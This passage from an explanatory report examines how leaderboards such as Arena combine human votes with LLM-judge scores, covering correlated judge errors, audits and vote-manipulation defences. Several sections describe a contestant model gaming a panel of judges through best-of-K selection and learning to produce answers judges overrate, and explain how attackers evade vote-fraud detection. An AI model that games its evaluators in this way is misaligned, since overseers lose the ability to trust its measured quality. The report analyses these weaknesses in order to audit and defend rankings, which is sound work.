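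The new result may be better if the discarded votes were careless, but agreement would have risen just as much if they were thoughtful votes that the AI wrongly rejected. This example is hypothetical. The closest documented case is X's filter for raters who disagree with final verdicts. In a simulation by Truong and colleagues, the filter failed once hostile raters could change those verdicts.

### How much a panel of scorers helps

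Averaging several scorers reduces a platform's dependence on any one of them only if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine LLM judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges said whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people.

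All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when they were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli summarised this as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above about 2.6 votes, because the formula approaches 1/φ as k grows.

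The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. A simulated panel with independent errors was right about 94% of the time. More sophisticated methods of combining the verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels, even with access to the correct answers. The judges included older models such as GPT-4o, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

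The formula also applies to a ranking with one AI scorer and one vote. If their errors were unrelated, they would count as two independent signals. At the correlation Kohli found between LLM judges, they would count as only 1.44. A scorer trained on the votes could easily correlate with them more strongly than that.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when a contestant searches for answers that such a panel overrates. They treat each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus an error. If every judge's errors have variance σ² and the average correlation between judges is ρ, the error in the average score of J judges has variance:

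v = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, v is 60% of a single judge's variance, compared with 20% if their errors were independent. Adding more judges can't reduce v below 50%, because averaging cancels only the errors that the judges don't share.

Disagreement between the judges reveals only the part of their error that averaging cancels. Suppose five judges all give an answer 8 out of 10. Its quality may be 8, or it may be 5, with its confident tone raising every judge's score. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no analysis of the judges' scores alone can distinguish shared errors from real quality. A platform needs an outside measure, such as an answer key, to tell them apart.

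Their main guarantee limits how much a contestant can gain by generating K answers and submitting the one with the highest average score. Leaving aside any error that affects all answers to a question equally, the expected overstatement of the chosen answer's quality is at most:

√(2v × ln K)

The expected loss in quality, compared with the best of the K answers, is at most twice that. These are the limits on overstatement when a single judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1:

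| Panel | Best of 32 answers | Best of 1,024 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Five judges, correlation 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Five judges, independent errors | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The limit rises slowly with the number of attempts, which helps the platform. But a contestant who tries 1,024 answers instead of 32 can cancel the whole benefit of replacing one judge with an unlimited number of correlated ones.

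The guarantee assumes that very large errors are no more common than in a suitable normal distribution. It can cover a contestant that adapts its answers to earlier scores, but only if the judges' errors stay within the same limits at every step. Afrin and Shihab note that this condition can fail during training. A platform's main worry is a contestant that learns to produce answers the judges misjudge, and such a contestant would violate the condition.

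They also compared ways of combining five reward models' scores on school maths problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the combined scores determined which one was selected. Averaging the five scores selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using one reward model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). Averaging reduced overstatement more clearly. None of the more elaborate rules, such as giving less weight to reward models with related errors, selected significantly more correct answers than the plain average.

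The test was hard for every method because only 3% of the small model's answers were correct. About 37% of the test problems had at least one correct answer, and picking answers by the plain average gave a correct one for 10%. Results could differ with stronger contestants.

To use the guarantee, a platform has to estimate the panel's shared error, which is harder with an imperfect measure of quality. If the platform compares the judges with votes, random errors in the votes look like mistakes the judges share. In a simulation where the true error variance was 0.625, estimates using one noisy measure of quality were as high as 1.626. Comparing the judges with two measures whose errors were unrelated gave an estimate of 0.623. Votes and expert checks might serve as the two measures, provided experts and voters don't tend to make the same mistakes.

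Afrin and Shihab turned this into a formal limit that doesn't require normally distributed errors, and tested it on the maths problems with 80 pairs of answers. The limit was valid but useless, because in all 855 configurations it was no tighter than the scoring scale. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

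## How can a combined ranking be audited?

Afrin and Shihab's formal limit on a panel's errors would need about 100,000 pairs of answers, but an auditor can answer simpler questions with about a thousand. The most basic question is whether the AI scores conflict with the votes more often than they used to.

### A random sample with both judgements

To measure disagreement, the auditor needs a random sample of items judged by both people and the AI scorer. This sample is cheap to produce on Arena, because people have already voted and the platform only has to run the scorer on the same answers. A thousand LLM verdicts cost about $3 at the prices Han and Kim paid, although fact-checks by search agents would cost more.

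The audit sample has to stay out of the scorer's training data, as do votes used to correct a scorer's bias. It also has to include items that an AI filter would normally keep from voters. For example, to find out how many good drafts the Community Writer's filters reject, X would have to show raters a random share of the rejected drafts.

Suppose the scorer and voters disagreed on 20% of items last quarter, and the auditor wants to notice if this rises to 25%. The number of items needed in each quarter is:

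n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two disagreement rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise.

| Rise in disagreement | Items needed per period |
|---|---|
| 20% to 22% | 6,500 |
| 20% to 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% to 30% | 290 |

The overall rate can hide a problem in one language or topic, so the auditor should also report the rate for each language and topic. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tested 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks, found that a judge's rank could change by up to 14 positions between benchmarks. But detecting the same rise in each group requires 1,090 items per group, or 10,900 for ten languages. With 20 groups, the auditor will also get one false alarm per period on average, so an alarm in a single group is best treated as a reason to draw a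 new sample from that group.

For each model, the direction of the disagreements matters more than their number. Suppose a model appears in 100 sampled battles, and the scorer and voters disagree on 20 of them. If the scorer favours the model in 10 and its opponents in 10, the model's win rate is unaffected. If the split is 18 to 2, the scorer overstates the win rate by 16 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. With 200 models, a random sample of 1,090 battles would include each one only about 11 times. The auditor would therefore have to sample some models more heavily and give their battles less weight in the overall rate.

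Chance agreement can also make a scorer look better than it is. In *Reliability without Validity*, Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 34 to 41 points lower than the match rate on MT-Bench.

Disagreement between the scorer and voters can rise even if the scorer hasn't changed. When the leading models become more alike, voters split more evenly, and the same scorer will match fewer of them. To check whether the scorer has changed, the auditor can run it every quarter on a fixed set of old items with recorded votes. Disagreement on these items can rise only if the scorer's verdicts have changed. If it rises only on new items, the cause is more likely to be a change in the voters, the prompts or the contestants.

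### How few votes decide the result

The auditor can also test how many votes would have to disappear before first place changed. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, did this for several rankings. The researchers, from MIT and IBM, included basketball for comparison:

| Ranking | Who judged | Results removed to change first place | Share |
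|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | Users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | LLM judges | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the researchers used an approximation:

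1. They fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to all the votes and began with the two models whose order was easiest to reverse.
2. They estimated how much the gap between these models would change if each vote were missing, treating the effects of several votes as a simple sum.
3. They removed the votes with the largest estimated effect.
4. They fitted the ratings again, without the approximation, to see whether the order had really changed.

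The last step confirms every reported reversal. But the search may miss a smaller set of votes that would have caused the same reversal, so the numbers in the table are upper limits. The search took less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

The votes with the most influence are usually upsets. In the Bradley-Terry model, a vote affects a model's rating in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, the difference is 0.95 if it loses and 0.05 if it wins, so one loss cancels 19 wins. In the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, a leading version of GPT-4 lost to the models in 43rd and 45th place. Without those losses, it would have swapped places with another version of GPT-4.

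The Decoder quotes Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, as saying that the voters may have mis-clicked or not paid attention. They may also have had good reasons. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 about both votes, it labelled them atypical, but an unusual preference can be sincere.

Fragility isn't evidence of manipulation. Two votes can decide first place only if the leaders are almost tied, and honest votes can be that close. The method also searches for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, and removing two random votes would almost never have the same effect. A robust result doesn't prove that the votes were honest either, because an attacker who adds thousands of false votes can give a model a large lead.

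Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking was more robust because it used expert judges and carefully written questions. But MT-Bench also had only six models, and a wide gap between the top two would make any ranking harder to overturn. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

In their slides on the study, the researchers cite a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data changes it. This seems too strict for a large leaderboard, where most votes are about other models. Removing about 86 wins would have erased the November leader's 7-point lead in Arena's text ranking. Those wins were about 0.001% of the leaderboard's 9 million votes, but 2% of the leader's own. The share of the leader's own votes is a better measure of how secure its position was.

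An auditor of a combined ranking should remove AI results as well as votes, because one AI result can count for much more than one vote. Arena fact-checks few battles but gives the fact-check results a quarter of the weight, so each one probably counts about 23 times as much as a vote. A few mistakes by the fact-checker could therefore affect the ranking as much as a hundred careless votes.

### Repeating the scorer's verdicts

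An AI scorer may give different verdicts on the same unchanged item. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) reported that LLM judges failed two reliability tests with pass marks set in advance. In the first, a model estimated the chance that each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was correct, then repeated the task soon afterwards. The rank correlation between the two runs was 0.40, below the required minimum of 0.90. In the second, a judge ranked ten candidates in each of 100 requests, then received identical requests at least a day later. It gave the same ranking for 78 of them, short of the required 99.

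Neither result is as bad as it sounds. In about 84% of the arithmetic problems, the four solutions were either all correct or all wrong, so there was little to rank. The estimates typically moved by less than 0.01 between runs, but that was enough to reorder solutions with nearly equal scores. The second test counted a whole ranking as different even if only two neighbours had swapped places. The judge's first choice stayed the same in 95 of the 100 requests, and 98.6% of pairs kept their order. Random changes that rare would lower a true win rate of 60% by about 0.1 percentage points.

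The rankings changed about as much within a day as between days. In a follow-up, 80.5% of rankings matched on the same day and 80.0% on different days, so the cause was noise in each call rather than gradual drift. Models from four providers had the same problem, with typical match rates from 74% to 88%. The identifying codes that some providers attach to their answers didn't help, because DeepSeek's rankings changed even though its code stayed the same.

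A likely cause is that providers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch slightly alters the calculations. Zhu and Zhang also ran a model on their own server with software designed to prevent this effect. Its rankings matched 98.7% of the time when the server was quiet, but only 89% when it was busy. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the commercial services vary for the same reason.

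One remedy is to combine several verdicts. In a simulation, two combined rankings agreed 98% of the time when each was based on five calls to the scorer, and 99.9% when each was based on nine. The platform has to fix the number of calls beforehand and keep all the results, since it could otherwise repeat a call until it got the answer it wanted. It should also measure the scorer's normal variation before choosing a pass mark. Zhu and Zhang chose their pass mark before measuring this variation, and found that no judge of the type they were testing could have passed.

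Even small variations in an AI judge's scores matter when contestants are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o Mini judge 200 items per task ten times. The resulting uncertainty in the average scores was about as large as the gaps between neighbouring models, so it recommends reading its rankings as broad tiers.

A scorer can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, a judge that always chose the answer on the left would give perfectly repeatable verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* found a milder form of this problem in two judges already in commercial use, whose verdicts were highly repeatable but severely biased by the answers' position. The auditor should also swap the answers and check that the judge still chooses the same answer in its new position.

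*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats reliability as several separate properties, including how a platform handles replies from the AI judge that it can't interpret. If the platform records these as ties without flagging them, a contestant whose answers confuse the judge will move towards a 50% win rate, so the auditor needs a record of these cases. The platform also needs to test each new version of the judge before switching to it, by having the old and new versions judge the same items.

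### Weighting several scorers

Some judges are much better than others at telling good answers from slightly worse ones. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate this ability together with the contestants' ratings. In their model, the chance that judge k prefers contestant i to contestant j is:

P(k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ))

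The ratings s are the same for all judges, while γₖ measures how strongly judge k responds to a difference between them. In one test, the highest γ was 3.51 and the lowest was 0.046. If two contestants' ratings differed by 0.5, the judge with the highest γ would choose the higher-rated one 85% of the time, and the judge with the lowest γ only 50.6%, which is close to chance. The method needs no answer key because it estimates each γ from how closely a judge's choices follow the ranking that best fits all the judges.

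If the platform counts all judges equally despite their differences, more data can make the result misleading. In simulations, the ratings settled on the wrong values while their margins of error kept shrinking, so the margins contained the true rating less and less often. The weighted method's margins remained accurate.

The weighted ranking was also closer to the human one when ten LLMs judged an old set of 20 models from Chatbot Arena. Its rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.9955, compared with 0.9699 when all judges counted equally. Models were typically about half a place from their human rank with weighting and 1.4 places without it.

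But γ doesn't measure whether a judge is right. If most judges favour long answers, a judge that shares this bias will get a high weight, and one that ignores length may get a low one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't account for biases that judges share. A platform therefore shouldn't use it to set a fact-checker's weight relative to voters. If the fact-checker often caught errors that voters missed, its choices would fit the common ranking poorly, so the method would give it less weight.

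### Defences against false votes

The auditor should also check whether the platform's defences remove false votes without losing too many honest ones. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* examined six defences, and Min and colleagues tested two others along with a version of the same statistical test. Neither study tried its defences on real voters, so most of the drawbacks in the last column are expected rather than measured.

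| Defence | Effect on an attacker | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Needs an email address, phone number or similar for each account | Some may leave, or behave differently without anonymity |
| Limit on votes per account | Needs more accounts | A limit at the median would restrict half of them |
| CAPTCHA for every vote | Pays a little more per vote | Extra work for every vote |
| Ignoring reused prompts | Needs a new prompt and classifier each time, for about $2.20 | Common questions count for less |
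| Suspending accounts that keep making the same choice | Lost 80% of the gain from one simple strategy | Someone who often skips or chooses a tie could lose votes |
| Statistical test for unusual voting | Gets caught if other votes are random | The test flags about 1% of honest accounts |
| Adding noise to the public ratings | Gets caught if votes copy the public ranking | Readers see a less accurate ranking |
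| Discarding unlikely results | Gained fewer places | Honest upsets disappear |

An attacker can get around most of these defences. The 80% reduction came from suspending accounts after 100 identical choices in a row, which caught attackers who always abstained when their model was absent. An attacker can avoid suspension by voting at random in those battles, but the statistical test catches random votes because they don't look like other people's. An attacker who uses the public ranking to vote like everyone else in those battles can pass that test too. In one of Min and colleagues' simulations, making about 20% of the votes normal cut the detection rate to 20% and reduced the attacker's gain in rank by less than 15%.

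Ignoring reused prompts looks like a stronger defence, because an attacker who needed 45,000 battles would have to spend about $99,000 on new prompts and classifiers. However, Min and colleagues trained one classifier that could recognise models from their answers to prompts it had never seen, which would avoid most of that cost.

The last defence discards a vote if the losing model was the clear favourite. The two best attacks still gained six and seven places under the strictest version, which applied whenever the favourite's predicted chance of winning was above 70%. With a threshold of 90%, they gained nine or ten. The filter also severely distorts the results of honest voting, because a model that truly wins 80% of its battles against a weaker one would appear to win all of them. It would also have discarded the two upsets that decided first place on Chatbot Arena, whether or not those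 votes were sincere.

If a platform discarded votes that contradict its AI scorer, it would remove far more honest votes than false ones. Suppose 1% of votes are false and half of those contradict the scorer, while 30% of honest votes also contradict it. Out of 100,000 votes, the platform would discard 500 false ones and 29,700 honest ones, and the other 500 false votes would still count. It would also lose the evidence it needs to measure the scorer's bias, because every remaining vote would agree with the scorer.

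Disagreement with the AI can still help the platform decide which accounts to investigate. Before discarding any votes, the platform should look for evidence that doesn't depend on which answer was better, such as votes cast faster than anyone could read or many accounts acting together. The auditor can then check a random sample of the discarded votes and how many votes each contestant lost.

No combination of these defences would stop an attacker who could pay many real people to vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* acknowledges this and aims instead to make manipulation more expensive.

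### Rules for resolving a disagreement

The platform needs rules for handling disagreements that remain after the auditor has ruled out noise and obvious abuse. It should choose them before it knows which contestants will benefit. Otherwise it could send one developer's bad result to experts and publish another's without review.

Expert review suits questions with a right answer, such as whether a claim is true. The experts shouldn't see the AI verdict or the vote before they decide. They should also review some items on which the scorer and voters agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. A sample of 1,090 items with 20% disagreement contains 218 disagreements. Reviewing all of these and 100 of the agreements would take about 40 to 55 hours, at the 7 to 10 minutes per comparison that researchers needed in Feng and colleagues' study. If the experts found no mistakes among the 100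 agreements, the true rate of shared mistakes would probably be below 3%.

A provisional label is more useful when the evidence is incomplete. Arena already labels AutoEval ratings and the early scores of models tested before release. The label needs a clear end point, such as 3,000 fresh votes, enough to give a votes-only rating a margin of error of about ±12 points. If the AI rated a model at 1,500 and the votes then put it at 1,475, the platform should check the AI scorer for bias before combining the two ratings. Removing the label after only a few votes would hide this discrepancy.

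If voters and the scorer value different things, the platform can publish both scores. Visitors to Arena can already compare each model's score with and without the factuality adjustment, and use the two to estimate its score on facts alone. If C is the combined score at the 25% weight, V the score on votes and F the score on facts, then:

F ≈ 4C − 3V

A model with 1,500 points on votes and 1,490 on the combined ranking would have about 1,460 on facts. This estimate is approximate, and it multiplies any error in the combined score by four. Publishing the facts score directly, with its own margin of error, would let readers choose a different weight.

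### What outsiders can check on Arena

Outsiders can reproduce Arena's calculations. In December 2025 it released *Arena-Rank*, the code that computes its ratings, because the older public version was no longer maintained. The package includes the Bradley-Terry model and the extension used for style control. The instructions show how to compute a ranking from a public set of about 140,000 votes. Anyone can therefore change the treatment of ties, look for influential votes or test the effect of style control.

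Outsiders can also study how rankings change. In April 2026, Arena released the full history of its published leaderboards, covering ten arenas and hundreds of models. Outsiders could use this history to check whether models tend to lose points after their first appearance, as they would if developers had published the luckiest of several versions. Changes in Arena's method could also lower scores, but Arena has logged these changes publicly since July 2025.

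Arena says that anyone can audit its leaderboard with the public data, but the public set of 140,000 votes is only about 1.6% of the text leaderboard's 9 million. Even if it were a random sample, the margins of error would be about eight times as wide, so a margin of ±3 points would become ±24. The public votes are therefore enough to test the code, but not to confirm the order of the leading models.

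Public code and a sample of votes also can't show which votes Arena discarded or which models it tested privately. Singh and colleagues learned about some of the private tests by asking. In a passage that Willison quotes, they say they contacted Arena in November 2024 because their model seemed to appear less often than commercial ones. To check these things routinely, an independent auditor would need confidential access to all the votes, including the discarded ones, and to the record of which models Arena showed and when.
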